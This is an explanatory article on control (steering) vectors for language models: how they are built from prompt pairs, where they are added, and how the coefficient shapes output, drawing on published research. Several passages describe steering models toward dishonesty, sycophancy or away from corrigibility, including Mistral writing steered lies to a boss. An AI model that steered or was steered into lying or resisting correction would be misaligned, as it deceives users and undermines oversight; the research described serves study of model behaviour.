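# Control vectors and prompt engineering: two ways to steer a language model, and how to set a vector's strength

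## What is a control vector?

A control vector is a list of numbers that a user adds to a language model's internal state while the model is generating text, to change its behaviour. The vector corresponds to a trait, such as cheerfulness or honesty. A number called the coefficient sets how strongly the vector pushes the output, and whether it pushes towards the trait or away from it. Prompt engineering, or prompting, is the older and much more common way to change a model's behaviour, and involves putting instructions or examples into the text that the model reads. Neither method retrains the model, and people often use them for the same purposes.

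In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a post on vgel.me, the developer Theia Vogel tests a "happy" vector on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Vogel used the same question each time, "What does being an AI feel like?" With no vector, the output was a disclaimer about not having feelings. With the vector added, the output described being an AI as "absolutely fantastic" and included an emoji. With the vector subtracted, the text drifted into feeling "worthless and unappreciated".

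### How a model gets from text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's list and the lists of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the list for one token at one layer an activation. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers. Nearly all language models since then use the same design, the transformer, at larger sizes.

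After the last layer, the model compares the activation of the final token with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A close match means a likely next token. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(h · u_y)

where x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, h is the final activation and u_y is the stored vector for y. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. The sign ∝ means that the model then divides by the total over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to one. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

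### The operation itself

Steering with a control vector adds one step to this process:

h ← h + αv

Here h is an activation somewhere in the stack, v is the control vector and α is the coefficient. In pseudocode, adapted from the vgel.me post, the step sits inside the loop over layers:

```
h = embed(tokens)                    # one list of numbers per token
for i, layer in enumerate(layers):
    if i in steered_layers:
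        h = h + alpha * v[i]         # the control vector
    h = h + layer(h)                 # ordinary processing
probabilities = softmax(h · output_vectors)
```

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways of adapting a model by what each one changes. In the code, prompting changes `tokens`, while fine-tuning, which is further training, changes the weights inside `layer`. A control vector changes `h` as the model runs, without changing the tokens or the weights. Setting α to zero restores the original model.

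The effect on the output is easiest to work out at the end of the stack, just before the model computes its probabilities. Replacing h with h + αv in the formula above multiplies the score of each token y by exp(α v · u_y). It therefore multiplies the odds of token a over token b by exp(α v · (u_a − u_b)). If v · u is 0.5 larger for "wonderful" than for "terrible", then α = 2 multiplies the odds of "wonderful" over "terrible" by about 2.7, α = 4 multiplies them by about 7.4, and α = −2 divides them by about 2.7.

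In practice, people usually add the vector much earlier. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) fitted vectors to make GPT-2 reproduce a chosen sentence and tried adding them at different depths. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of the 12 scored 100, while those added right before the output scored 6.7, which the researchers attributed to how little processing remains after that point. When a vector is added halfway up, the layers between that point and the output are not linear, so the formula for the odds no longer applies and the effect of a given α has to be found by experiment.

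A control vector, like an ordinary layer, adds numbers to the residual stream, but a layer computes what it adds from the text, while v is the same whatever the text is. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation, because the formula ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can leave two prompts with quite different amounts of it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tried computing a new vector for each input by running it under two contrasting prompts and taking the difference. This steered the model better than a fixed vector did, but it took more than three times as much computation overall, since adding a fixed vector takes almost none.

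### Traits as directions

It is a little surprising that control vectors work. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Activation Addition* that adding numbers to a half-finished computation would wreck it in most programs. Their explanation is geometrical. An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a vector is an arrow in that space. If the arrow from hateful text to loving text is roughly the same in many contexts, then adding it to an activation should move the activation towards the loving side, whatever the sentence is about.

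The idea goes back at least to 2013, to the vectors that earlier models assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts with this example and shows that the pattern was fragile. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on the original kind of analogy test and under 30% on a larger benchmark.

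The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. It remains a working hypothesis, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The arrow from Monday to Tuesday therefore points in a different direction from the arrow from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can mean "one day later".

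The weak form is the claim that some features are directions. It has a good deal of support, with published cases for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because it only claims that some features are directions. They want researchers to state the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time.

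For steering, it matters whether the model uses a direction when it produces text, because a researcher may be able to read a trait from the activations along a direction the model doesn't use. Zou and colleagues saw this in Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open model of 2023, when they tried several statistical methods of finding a direction that separates pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, gave the direction that told the scenarios apart most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing that direction did little or nothing to the model's behaviour. The difference between the average activations of the two groups did best across all their tests.

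The theory also doesn't explain why steering works best in the middle layers, as experiments keep finding. The proofs that language models should develop linear structure concern the last layer, where the formula for the odds holds. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Ostermann and colleagues answer that steering does not need perfect linearity, only places in the network where an added vector has a predictable effect. That seems right, but it means each new vector has to be tested, because an honesty vector that works in one model is weak evidence that a sarcasm vector will work in another.

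### Who can use one

Anyone who can send text to a model can write a prompt. Adding a control vector requires intervening in the loop shown above, so a person needs control over the running model. They must either work for the developer or use a model whose weights the developer has published, which they can run on their own machine. Turner and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, because a customer who uses a model through an ordinary paid interface can only send and receive text and has no access to the activations.

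Vogel's experiments used downloadable weights. Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, but in 2024 researchers at Anthropic, its developer, found a direction in it for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues describe how strengthening that direction steered the output towards the bridge.

For those who do have access, making a vector takes little computing time. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. The greater inconvenience is having to choose a layer and a coefficient, which a prompt doesn't require. Turner and colleagues concede that this makes their method less user-friendly than writing an instruction.

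### Where the method came from

Researchers working on image generators were the first to steer along internal directions, such as one that could put a smile on a face. For language models, Subramani and colleagues were using the term "steering vector" by May 2022. They found each vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train the models, and needed a separate run for every target sentence. But they also tried a method very like the modern one. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences and those of 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, took the difference between the two averages, and multiplied it by a factor λ. A sentence about very bland desserts came out unchanged with λ at 1, but called the desserts "very tasty" with λ at 1.5.

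In work that first appeared in May 2023, Turner and colleagues made control vectors without optimisation. They ran GPT-2-XL on a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a number they called the injection coefficient and added the result near the start of a new prompt. With the love vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

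In October 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the same family of techniques to honesty, emotion, bias, power-seeking and memorised text, to detect them in a model's activations and to control them. In December Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs and averaged the differences, which reduces the noise in the vector. They added the averaged vector at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt, and tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. In one example, a user proposes eating nothing but dessert. With the sycophancy vector at a coefficient of 2, the model replied enthusiastically, and at −2 it warned about sugar and calories.

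Most of this research was about safety and understanding networks. Vogel's early 2024 post on vgel.me looked at how control vectors compare in practice with "plain old prompt engineering". It came with repeng, a small Python library that makes a vector in about a minute. Vogel thinks the two methods overlap, because the contrasting prompts used to make a vector already express the trait in words. The vector keeps the direction those words produce, and the coefficient sets the strength, so a user can turn the trait up or down without rewriting any prompts.

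"Control vector" and "steering vector" mean the same thing, and neither name has become standard. Subramani, Turner and Panickssery all write "steering vector". Vogel writes "control vector" and credits the idea to Zou and colleagues, who mainly write "reading vectors" and "contrast vectors". The wider field is called representation engineering, activation engineering or activation steering, and it has grown quickly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and counted over 100 released within a single year.

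## How is a control vector made from pairs of prompts?

Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite cancels most of what the two prompts share and leaves an estimate of what the trait adds. Researchers differ in how they write the pairs, which activations they record, and how they combine hundreds of differences into one direction.

### From a template to a set of differences

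Vogel published the whole script for an honesty vector on vgel.me. It begins with an instruction to the model: "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world." The negative prompt replaces "honest" with "untruthful". Zou and colleagues had used "dishonest", which also changes "an" to "a", so Vogel's two prompts differ slightly less from each other.

After the instruction, the script adds the start of a reply. These openings come from a list of about 300 simple facts that Vogel took from Zou and colleagues. The script makes many pairs from each fact by cutting it short after one token, then after two, and so on. The first pair ends in "The" and the second in "The Earth". The script always drops at least the last five tokens, so the model has something left to complete.

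Both prompts in a pair end in the same token, such as "Earth". That token's activation can differ between the two prompts only because of the earlier word "honest" or "untruthful", which affects it through attention, the part of each layer that lets one token's activation draw on the tokens before it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording the activation at the last token, where attention has already gathered the earlier context. Zou and colleagues explain that cutting the reply at many points helps because honesty is something a model does while producing text, so it should affect the activations at every new token of the reply.

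The script then runs Mistral-7B on every prompt, stores the last token's activation at each layer, and subtracts:

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the honest prompt of pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the untruthful one. For each layer, the script reduces the differences between these activations to a single vector.

To get a vector for a concept, such as happiness, rather than a way of behaving, Zou and colleagues keep the instruction fixed and vary the content. The model reads a scenario and a question about how much happiness it contains, and the researchers record the activation just before the answer. Each pair consists of two different scenarios. They found that 5 to 128 pairs were typically enough, and that even random pairs, with no labels to show which scenario was happier, often worked. Two random scenarios will usually differ somewhat in happiness, which seems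 to be enough.

### One pair of prompts

The simplest method uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", instead of a dataset. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a later version of their paper on Activation Addition. The user pads the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. This produces one vector per position, and the user adds these vectors in order to the new prompt's activations, starting at its first token. The change affects later tokens through attention.

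Turner and colleagues started their prompts with a space because GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats " weddings" as one token but splits "Weddings" into three. They also found that adding the vector at later positions steered the model more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

The negative prompt matters a great deal because subtracting its activation removes what the two prompts have in common. The activation for "Love", for example, includes whatever the model computes for any single word at the start of a text, and so does the activation for "Hate". When Turner and colleagues used "Love" with an empty negative prompt, GPT-2-XL still continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk". But that run added the vector at layer 10, and they report that the love vector works best at layer 6, so the missing "Hate" may not fully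 explain the failure. Some of their vectors do work with a neutral negative prompt. Repeated spaces worked best for this, and GPT-2's end-of-text token worked notably badly.

A single pair is quick to try, but the resulting vector rests on one example. Turner and colleagues say they tried several pairs to find ones that worked, and left out one of their 12 demonstrations because its first three outputs were unimpressive. On a second model, Llama-1-13B, three vectors failed: one for anger, one for avoiding talk of injury, and one meant to make the model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

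### The average of many pairs

A made-up example shows what more pairs add. Suppose that an activation has only three numbers, which track honesty, topic and formality, in that order. Two pairs of prompts give these activations:

| | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 4) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |

The topic changes from pair to pair but is the same within each pair, so subtraction removes it. Formality differs by 1 within each pair, but in opposite directions. A vector made from pair 1 alone would be (2, 0, 1), about 27 degrees away from pure honesty. Averaging the two differences cancels the formality and gives (2, 0, 0).

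In general, with N pairs, the formula is

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

If the unwanted part of each difference is random and independent of the others, averaging N differences shrinks it by a factor of √N. With 300 pairs, about one-seventeenth of it remains. Subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive activation gives the same vector, which is why the method is called "difference in means". The prompts are paired so that the same topics appear equally on both sides, but the pairing doesn't affect the arithmetic.

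Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ by a single token. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question followed by an answer letter, with the positive prompt ending in one letter and the negative prompt in the other. In one question, a user asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in slang, and the answers are (A) yes and (B) no. They record the activations at the answer letter, take the difference within each pair, and average these differences over the dataset.

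### The first principal component

Zou and colleagues, and later Vogel, mostly use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of the average. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, called the first principal component. Zou and colleagues report that PCA can work better on differences within pairs than on unpaired activations, if the two members of each pair differ only in the trait.

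PCA can give the wrong vector here because it normally centres the data first, subtracting the average of all the points from each one. In the example above, the average difference is (2, 0, 0), which is the honesty vector, so centring removes it. Pair 1 becomes (0, 0, 1) and pair 2 becomes (0, 0, −1). All the remaining spread lies along formality, so the first principal component is (0, 0, 1), a formality vector that the user would mislabel "honesty".

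Zou and colleagues' formula avoids this by multiplying difference i by (−1)ⁱ, which reverses every other difference. The two differences become (−2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −1). Their average is (0, 0, −1), so centring leaves (−2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the first principal component lies along honesty. For concepts such as happiness, random pairs have the same effect, since the happier scenario comes first in some pairs and second in others. Including every difference twice, once with each sign, would also work, because the average would be zero and centring would remove nothing.

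| Method | Vector in the example |
|---|---|
| Pair 1 alone | (2, 0, 1) |
| Difference in means | (2, 0, 0) |
| PCA on the plain differences | (0, 0, 1) |
| PCA with alternating signs | (1, 0, 0) |

PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) describe the same line, and a user who adds the wrong one will make the model less honest. To choose the sign, Zou and colleagues project labelled examples onto the direction and reverse it if the positive examples have lower values than the negative ones. A difference in means doesn't need this check, because subtracting the negative average from the positive one already fixes the sign. Zou and colleagues also scale all the differences to the same length before running PCA, so that a few large ones can't dominate the result.

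Vogel's library, repeng, follows the convention that a positive coefficient pushes towards the positive prompts. It is less clear whether the library avoids the centring problem. A user, bamdad, reports in *Two bugs in repeng* that its method for paired differences applies PCA to the plain differences, and that centring then removes the concept when every pair has the same positive prompt. In bamdad's example, the positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompts covered other topics. The resulting vector was the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, so it contained nothing about oceans.

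The evidence came from comparing directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Ignoring sign, repeng's vector and the component of the negatives had a similarity of 1.000 at every layer. When bamdad split the data in half and used each method to make a vector from each half, the two PCA vectors had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, and the two difference-in-means vectors had a similarity of about 0.98.

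This report comes from a single user, who makes no claim about ordinary pairs, where the positive prompt also varies. Vogel's happiness and honesty vectors clearly work, possibly because a trait has more effect in some pairs than in others. If the two differences were (1, 0, 0.5) and (3, 0, −0.5), the mean would still be (2, 0, 0), but centring would leave (−1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5), which lie mostly along the honesty direction. Some datasets may not have enough of this variation, but a difference in means doesn't depend on it.

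A second problem described in the same report is that, for models of ordinary size, repeng's PCA uses a randomised calculation without a fixed starting point, so identical data give a slightly different vector on each run. The variation was too small to notice for strong traits, but for weak or abstract ones the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. The steering-vectors library, as described in *train steering vector*, uses the average by default, taken at the final token. The average seems the better choice for most users, since it is simpler and gives the same vector every time.

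### What else the pairs contain

Averaging removes only what varies randomly from pair to pair. If every honest prompt in the example were also one unit more formal than its partner, both differences would be (2, 0, 1), and the mean would still be (2, 0, 1) with a thousand such pairs. Using the vector to make the model more honest would then also make it more formal. Fixing this requires pairs whose two prompts are equally formal.

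Vogel had trouble several times writing prompts that differed only in the intended trait. For a vector that makes Mistral sound as if it has taken psychedelic drugs, the obvious opposite is "sober", but that word mostly concerns alcohol, so the vector would have mixed alcohol with psychedelics. Vogel wrote "sober from psychedelic drugs" instead, which is odd English but keeps the two phrases parallel. Vogel had less success with a vector for self-awareness. The prompts contrasted "self-aware, with deep self-knowledge" with its opposite, and the steered model described itself as a system for analysing human emotions. Adding mindfulness to the prompt made it talk like a therapist. Vogel did not find prompts that avoided these associations, and challenged readers to write some.

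Other pairs in the same post also look confounded, though Vogel doesn't describe them that way. The laziness prompt includes "bare-minimum short responses", so the vector may be partly about length. The creativity vector uses "creative", "unpredictable" and "insane" on the positive side, with "normal" among the negatives. If this vector makes a story stranger, any of the three positive words could be the reason.

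Even when a pair of prompts looks clean, the resulting vector can capture a broader concept than the user intended. Vogel's honesty prompts all tell the model how to behave. But when Vogel asked Mistral whether a person who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions, adding the honesty vector changed its answer to yes, and subtracting it produced a firm no. The vector seems to represent honesty in general, including other people's. This is an off-target effect for a user who wants the model to tell the truth, and the user could not have predicted it from the wording of the pairs.

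The multiple-choice format adds a confound, the answer letter. If the honest answer were always (A), the vector would contain the difference between "A" and "B" along with honesty. Each letter therefore has to be the positive answer about half the time, so that the letter difference cancels out. Panickssery and colleagues checked their data by plotting the activations in two dimensions. The points always separated by letter, but in a good dataset they should also separate by behaviour. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the refusal data showed no separation by behaviour at layer 9 and a clear one at layer 10. Such a plot is easy to make and can reveal a poor dataset before anyone steers with it.

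### Which layer and which token

The separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the network for all the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues studied. *Comparing representation vectors between Llama 2 base and chat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related pattern in Llama 2 7B. The vectors for one trait changed direction considerably from layer to layer in the first third of the model, and much more smoothly after about layer 11. The post suggests that by then the model has extracted what it needs to represent an abstract idea, and the later layers mostly preserve it.

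Researchers choose the layer by trial. They make a vector at every layer, add each one at the layer it came from, and measure the effect. Panickssery and colleagues did this with coefficients of 1 and −1 on 50 questions they had kept out of the dataset. The best layers were 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13B model, and they varied little between behaviours. Turner and colleagues found more variation in GPT-2-XL. Their love vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories, which they regard as more abstract, did better at layer 23.

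Vogel steers 13 layers at once, from the fifth to the seventeenth counted back from the output. A change at an early layer alters the activations at all the later ones, so a vector computed for the unsteered model may no longer fit there. Zou and colleagues point out this problem for vectors they compute afresh for each input. They start with the earliest layer, apply its vector, compute the next layer's vector with that change in place, and continue through the later layers.

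Activations are usually recorded at the last token, but another token sometimes works better. Zou and colleagues also tried the token that names the concept, such as "happiness" in a question about happiness. They measured how accurately Llama 2 7B Chat's happiness direction judged scenarios, with and without an answer suggested by the user, which could be wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 67.8% with activations from the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% with activations from the word "happiness". The word comes before the answer, so its activation may hold less of what the model is about to reply. The test measured how well the direction reads a trait from activations, not how well it steers the model.

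### Vectors made by training

Subtraction finds a direction that separates two groups of prompts and relies on that direction to change the output. Gradient descent optimises the output directly. The researcher collects prompts x with desired replies y, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adjusts the numbers in v to maximise

Σ log P(y | x, with v added)

At each step, a backward pass through the network computes how a small change in each number of v would affect the probability of the replies. Subramani and colleagues made their sentence vectors this way.

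A trained vector always influences the replies it was trained on, while a direction chosen only because it separates the prompts well may not. But training needs more memory and computing time, and the vector can pick up anything that makes the training replies more likely, including their length or recurring phrases. Turner and colleagues stress that their own method needs no backward pass, so it works on any machine that can run the model.

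Zou and colleagues use pairs of prompts to train adapters, which are small matrices attached to the model's weights. For each input, they compute the difference between the model's activations on a positive and a negative version of the prompt. They then train the adapters until the activations on the plain prompt match the original activations plus α times that difference. They can merge the trained adapters into the weights, so steering needs no extra computation. However, the user gets a modified model instead of a separate vector, and has to choose α before training.

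Some newer methods don't use labelled data. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans extract a gender direction by probability weighting and use it to measure and change how models represent gender.

### Why the same recipe works for some traits and inputs only

Panickssery and colleagues used one procedure for seven behaviours and got very uneven results. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction from the developers) with a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. These runs all used layer 13. Layer 14 or 15 is usually better in that model, so a different layer might have helped.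 Even so, the sycophancy result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method steers all seven behaviours consistently on such questions.

Averages can also hide what happens to individual inputs. If a vector moves 70 inputs one unit in the intended direction and 30 one unit the other way, the average effect is 0.4, which looks like a modest success. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found substantial limits to the method's reliability, even on inputs like those in the dataset. Vectors had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all.

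For some concepts, Tan and colleagues attribute much of the variation between inputs to spurious biases. In multiple-choice data, an obvious candidate is a preference for one answer letter. When they changed the prompts around the questions, many vectors still worked, but several failed after changes that a user might reasonably make. A vector was somewhat more likely to work after a change if the model behaved similarly with the original and changed prompts, although the researchers say that this explains only part of the pattern.

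Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict how well a vector will steer from the activations used to make it. Braun made difference-in-means vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, then compared how well they steered. Two measurements of the activations predicted which vectors steered well.

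Braun measures how well the pairs agree by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. In the example with honesty and formality, both differences have a similarity of 0.89 with the mean. If the differences were instead (2, 0, 6) and (2, 0, −6), the mean would still be (2, 0, 0), but the similarity would be only 0.32. According to Braun's results, a vector made from pairs that agree this little is less likely to steer reliably.

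The other measurement is how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun projects all of them onto the line through the two groups' averages, then compares the distance between the averages with the spread within each group. In the example, the positive activations have honesty values of 2 and 3, and the negative ones have values of 0 and 1. The averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the distance is four times the spread. Steering tends to be unreliable when the groups overlap heavily.

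Both measurements use activations that the researcher has already recorded, so they need almost no extra computation, and a low score is a good reason to reconsider the pairs before trying coefficients. Braun goes further and concludes that vectors fail when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a single direction. But badly written pairs would also produce low agreement, even for a trait that has a single direction. Braun has some evidence that the wording was not the main problem. Seven ways of wording the prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and their results rose and fell together across the datasets. This evidence doesn't rule out faults in the questions themselves, and it comes from a single model released in 2023.

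## What happens to the output as the coefficient changes?

A control vector with a small coefficient changes a few words, and one with a large coefficient makes the text incoherent. The useful values lie in between. Vogel's post on vgel.me shows this with the honesty vector for Mistral-7B. Vogel told the model that it was late for work after a party and didn't want to lose its job, then asked what it would tell its boss.

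| Coefficient | Mistral's answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | The sky was green today, and the pencil in its pocket is a secret weapon |
| −1.5 | The party was a work event, and it had to stay late to finish important projects |
| −0.3 | An apology for staying out too late at "a social gathering" |
| 0 | An apology that blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
| +2 | A promise to be honest, an apology and some words about punctuality |
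| +3 | "a global pandemic that has caused a global pandemic", over and over |

The lies get wilder towards the top of the table, but honesty doesn't change steadily with the coefficient. At −0.3 the model admits to a night out, which it hides in the unsteered letter. At +2 it promises to be honest and never mentions the party. Vogel had the model take the most likely token at every step, so there is only one answer per coefficient. A tiny change in the probabilities can therefore alter an early word and everything after it.

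The effect also depends on whether the vector is added or subtracted. At strength 2, subtracting it produced grammatical nonsense, while adding it produced an ordinary apology. The loop at +3 appeared even though Vogel had turned on a penalty for repeated tokens.

### Why a word becomes more likely and then less likely

A control vector added just before the output changes each token's score, called its logit, by a fixed amount per unit of α. Softmax, the exponential formula given earlier, then turns the logits into probabilities. In the example of the late employee, suppose there are only three tokens, where the first begins an absurd lie, the second a plausible lie and the third the truth. Their logits start at 0, 1 and 2 and rise by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of α, which here measures how strongly the user subtracts the honesty vector.

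| α | Absurd lie | Plausible lie | Truth | Either lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The logit of the plausible lie never stops rising. Its probability falls after α = 1 because the logit of the absurd lie rises twice as fast, and the three probabilities have to add up to one. The rate of change for each token is

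dp/dα = p × (s − s̄)

where s is the token's own slope, meaning the rise in its logit per unit of α, and s̄ is the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. At α = 0 the average is 0.42. The plausible lie has a slope of 1, so it gains. At α = 1 the average has reached 1 and the plausible lie is at its peak. Beyond that the average is above 1, and it loses.

With these numbers, the plausible lie is never the most likely token, so a model that always picks the top token would switch directly from the truth to the absurd lie. If the plausible lie's logit started at 1.5 instead of 1, it would be the most likely token between α = 0.5 and α = 1.5. Vogel's series may include a similar range, since a coefficient of −1.5 gave a believable lie and −2 did not. A model makes a hundred or so such choices in a real reply, and each one changes the text that later choices depend on.

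### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that nearly every token's probability rises and falls like this in a simplified language model. The model has no layers and stores one activation for each training text, which it multiplies by a matrix to get the logits. Adding αv to the activation therefore changes each logit in proportion to α, as in the example.

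The training data are simple too. The vocabulary splits into concepts that don't overlap, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each text contains tokens from only one concept, though the next token may come from another. Every token has the same probability after any text of its own concept and a lower one after any other text, so "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". The researchers assume the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. They concede that real texts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

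They make the control vector as a difference in means, from q texts that belong to the target concept and q texts that don't. In this setting the slope of each token's logit is a quantity they call its log-odds:

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over the positive texts − average over the negative texts

Here z is a token and c is a text. The probability of z after steering is

p(z | c) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′ | c) exp(αM(z′))

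where the sum runs over all tokens z′. A token that is ten times as likely after the positive texts as after the negative ones has log-odds of about 2.3, and each unit of α multiplies its weight by ten. Under the assumptions, every token of the target concept has positive log-odds, and every other token has log-odds of zero or less.

Increasing α shifts probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average in the formula for dp/dα keeps rising. A token gains probability until the average overtakes its own log-odds and loses it from then on, so its probability peaks exactly once. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, which always gain, and those with the lowest, which always lose. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. So in some range of α, unrelated tokens are already losing probability while many tokens of the target concept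 are still gaining it, and the researchers suggest that steering works best in this range. The peaks also move with the prompt, so a coefficient that suits one prompt may be too high for another.

The total probability of all the tokens in the target concept changes more smoothly. It always increases with α, following an S-shaped curve that levels off near one. In the last column of the table above, the total for lying rises from 0.335 to 0.998, even though the probability of one of its two tokens has fallen almost to zero by the end. The model can therefore be almost certain to express the concept when it has only one word left for it. This could plausibly cause loops like the one Vogel saw at +3, although the theory doesn't explain why honesty in particular kept producing "the global pandemic".

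### What steering does to prediction

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering raises it by about

½ × Var(M) × α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds, computed for each text with the model's own probabilities and averaged over the texts. The formula has no term in α alone, so the first small step in either direction costs almost nothing and the cost then grows faster and faster. In the three-token example, if real text follows the unsteered probabilities, cross-entropy rises by 0.06 at α = 0.5, by 0.27 at α = 1 and by 1.15 at α = 2. Each doubling of α multiplies the damage by a little more than four.

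The researchers conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This follows almost directly from their assumption of perfect training, because any change to a perfect prediction makes it worse. Their conclusion is also about how well the model predicts ordinary text, which is often not what the user wants. Someone who subtracts a sycophancy vector, for example, wants replies that the model would not otherwise have predicted.

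At very large α, a real transformer behaves differently from the simplified model. It rescales each activation to a standard size before each layer processes it, and again before computing the logits. If αv is enormous, the original activation is a negligible part of the sum, so only the direction of v remains after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. Cross-entropy stops rising at this point because the model's predictions can't become any less related to the text.

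They looked at what the models favoured at α = 200. A joy vector put "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most likely tokens, and a mathematics vector put "algebra" and "Pythagorean" there. The lying vector's list included "absurd" and "thieves", but also "truth". (Vogel's text broke down at 3. The two scales can't be compared, because the vectors and the activations have different lengths.)

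### How well the theory fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with twelve concepts such as joy, evil, lying and medicine. Steering the middle or late layers consistently produced the rise and fall of individual tokens. Steering early layers raised tokens that were less often related to the concept. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was lowest near α = 0 and levelled off at both extremes of α in every model.

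The tokens that dominated at large α had the most extreme log-odds when the researchers steered the last layer, as the explanation implies, but generally not when they steered a middle layer. The non-linear layers between the steered layer and the output evidently change which tokens dominate.

The S-curve was the least reliable prediction, and the researchers describe it as "more often true than false". They generated 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. Joy gave clean curves, while lying and the Llama 2 model gave messier ones. Sometimes the most likely token at a certain strength was a full stop or a dash, and the concept disappeared from the output, then returned as the coefficient changed further. The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B had an early bump because the judge model had counted words such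 as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving it a stricter instruction removed most of the bump.

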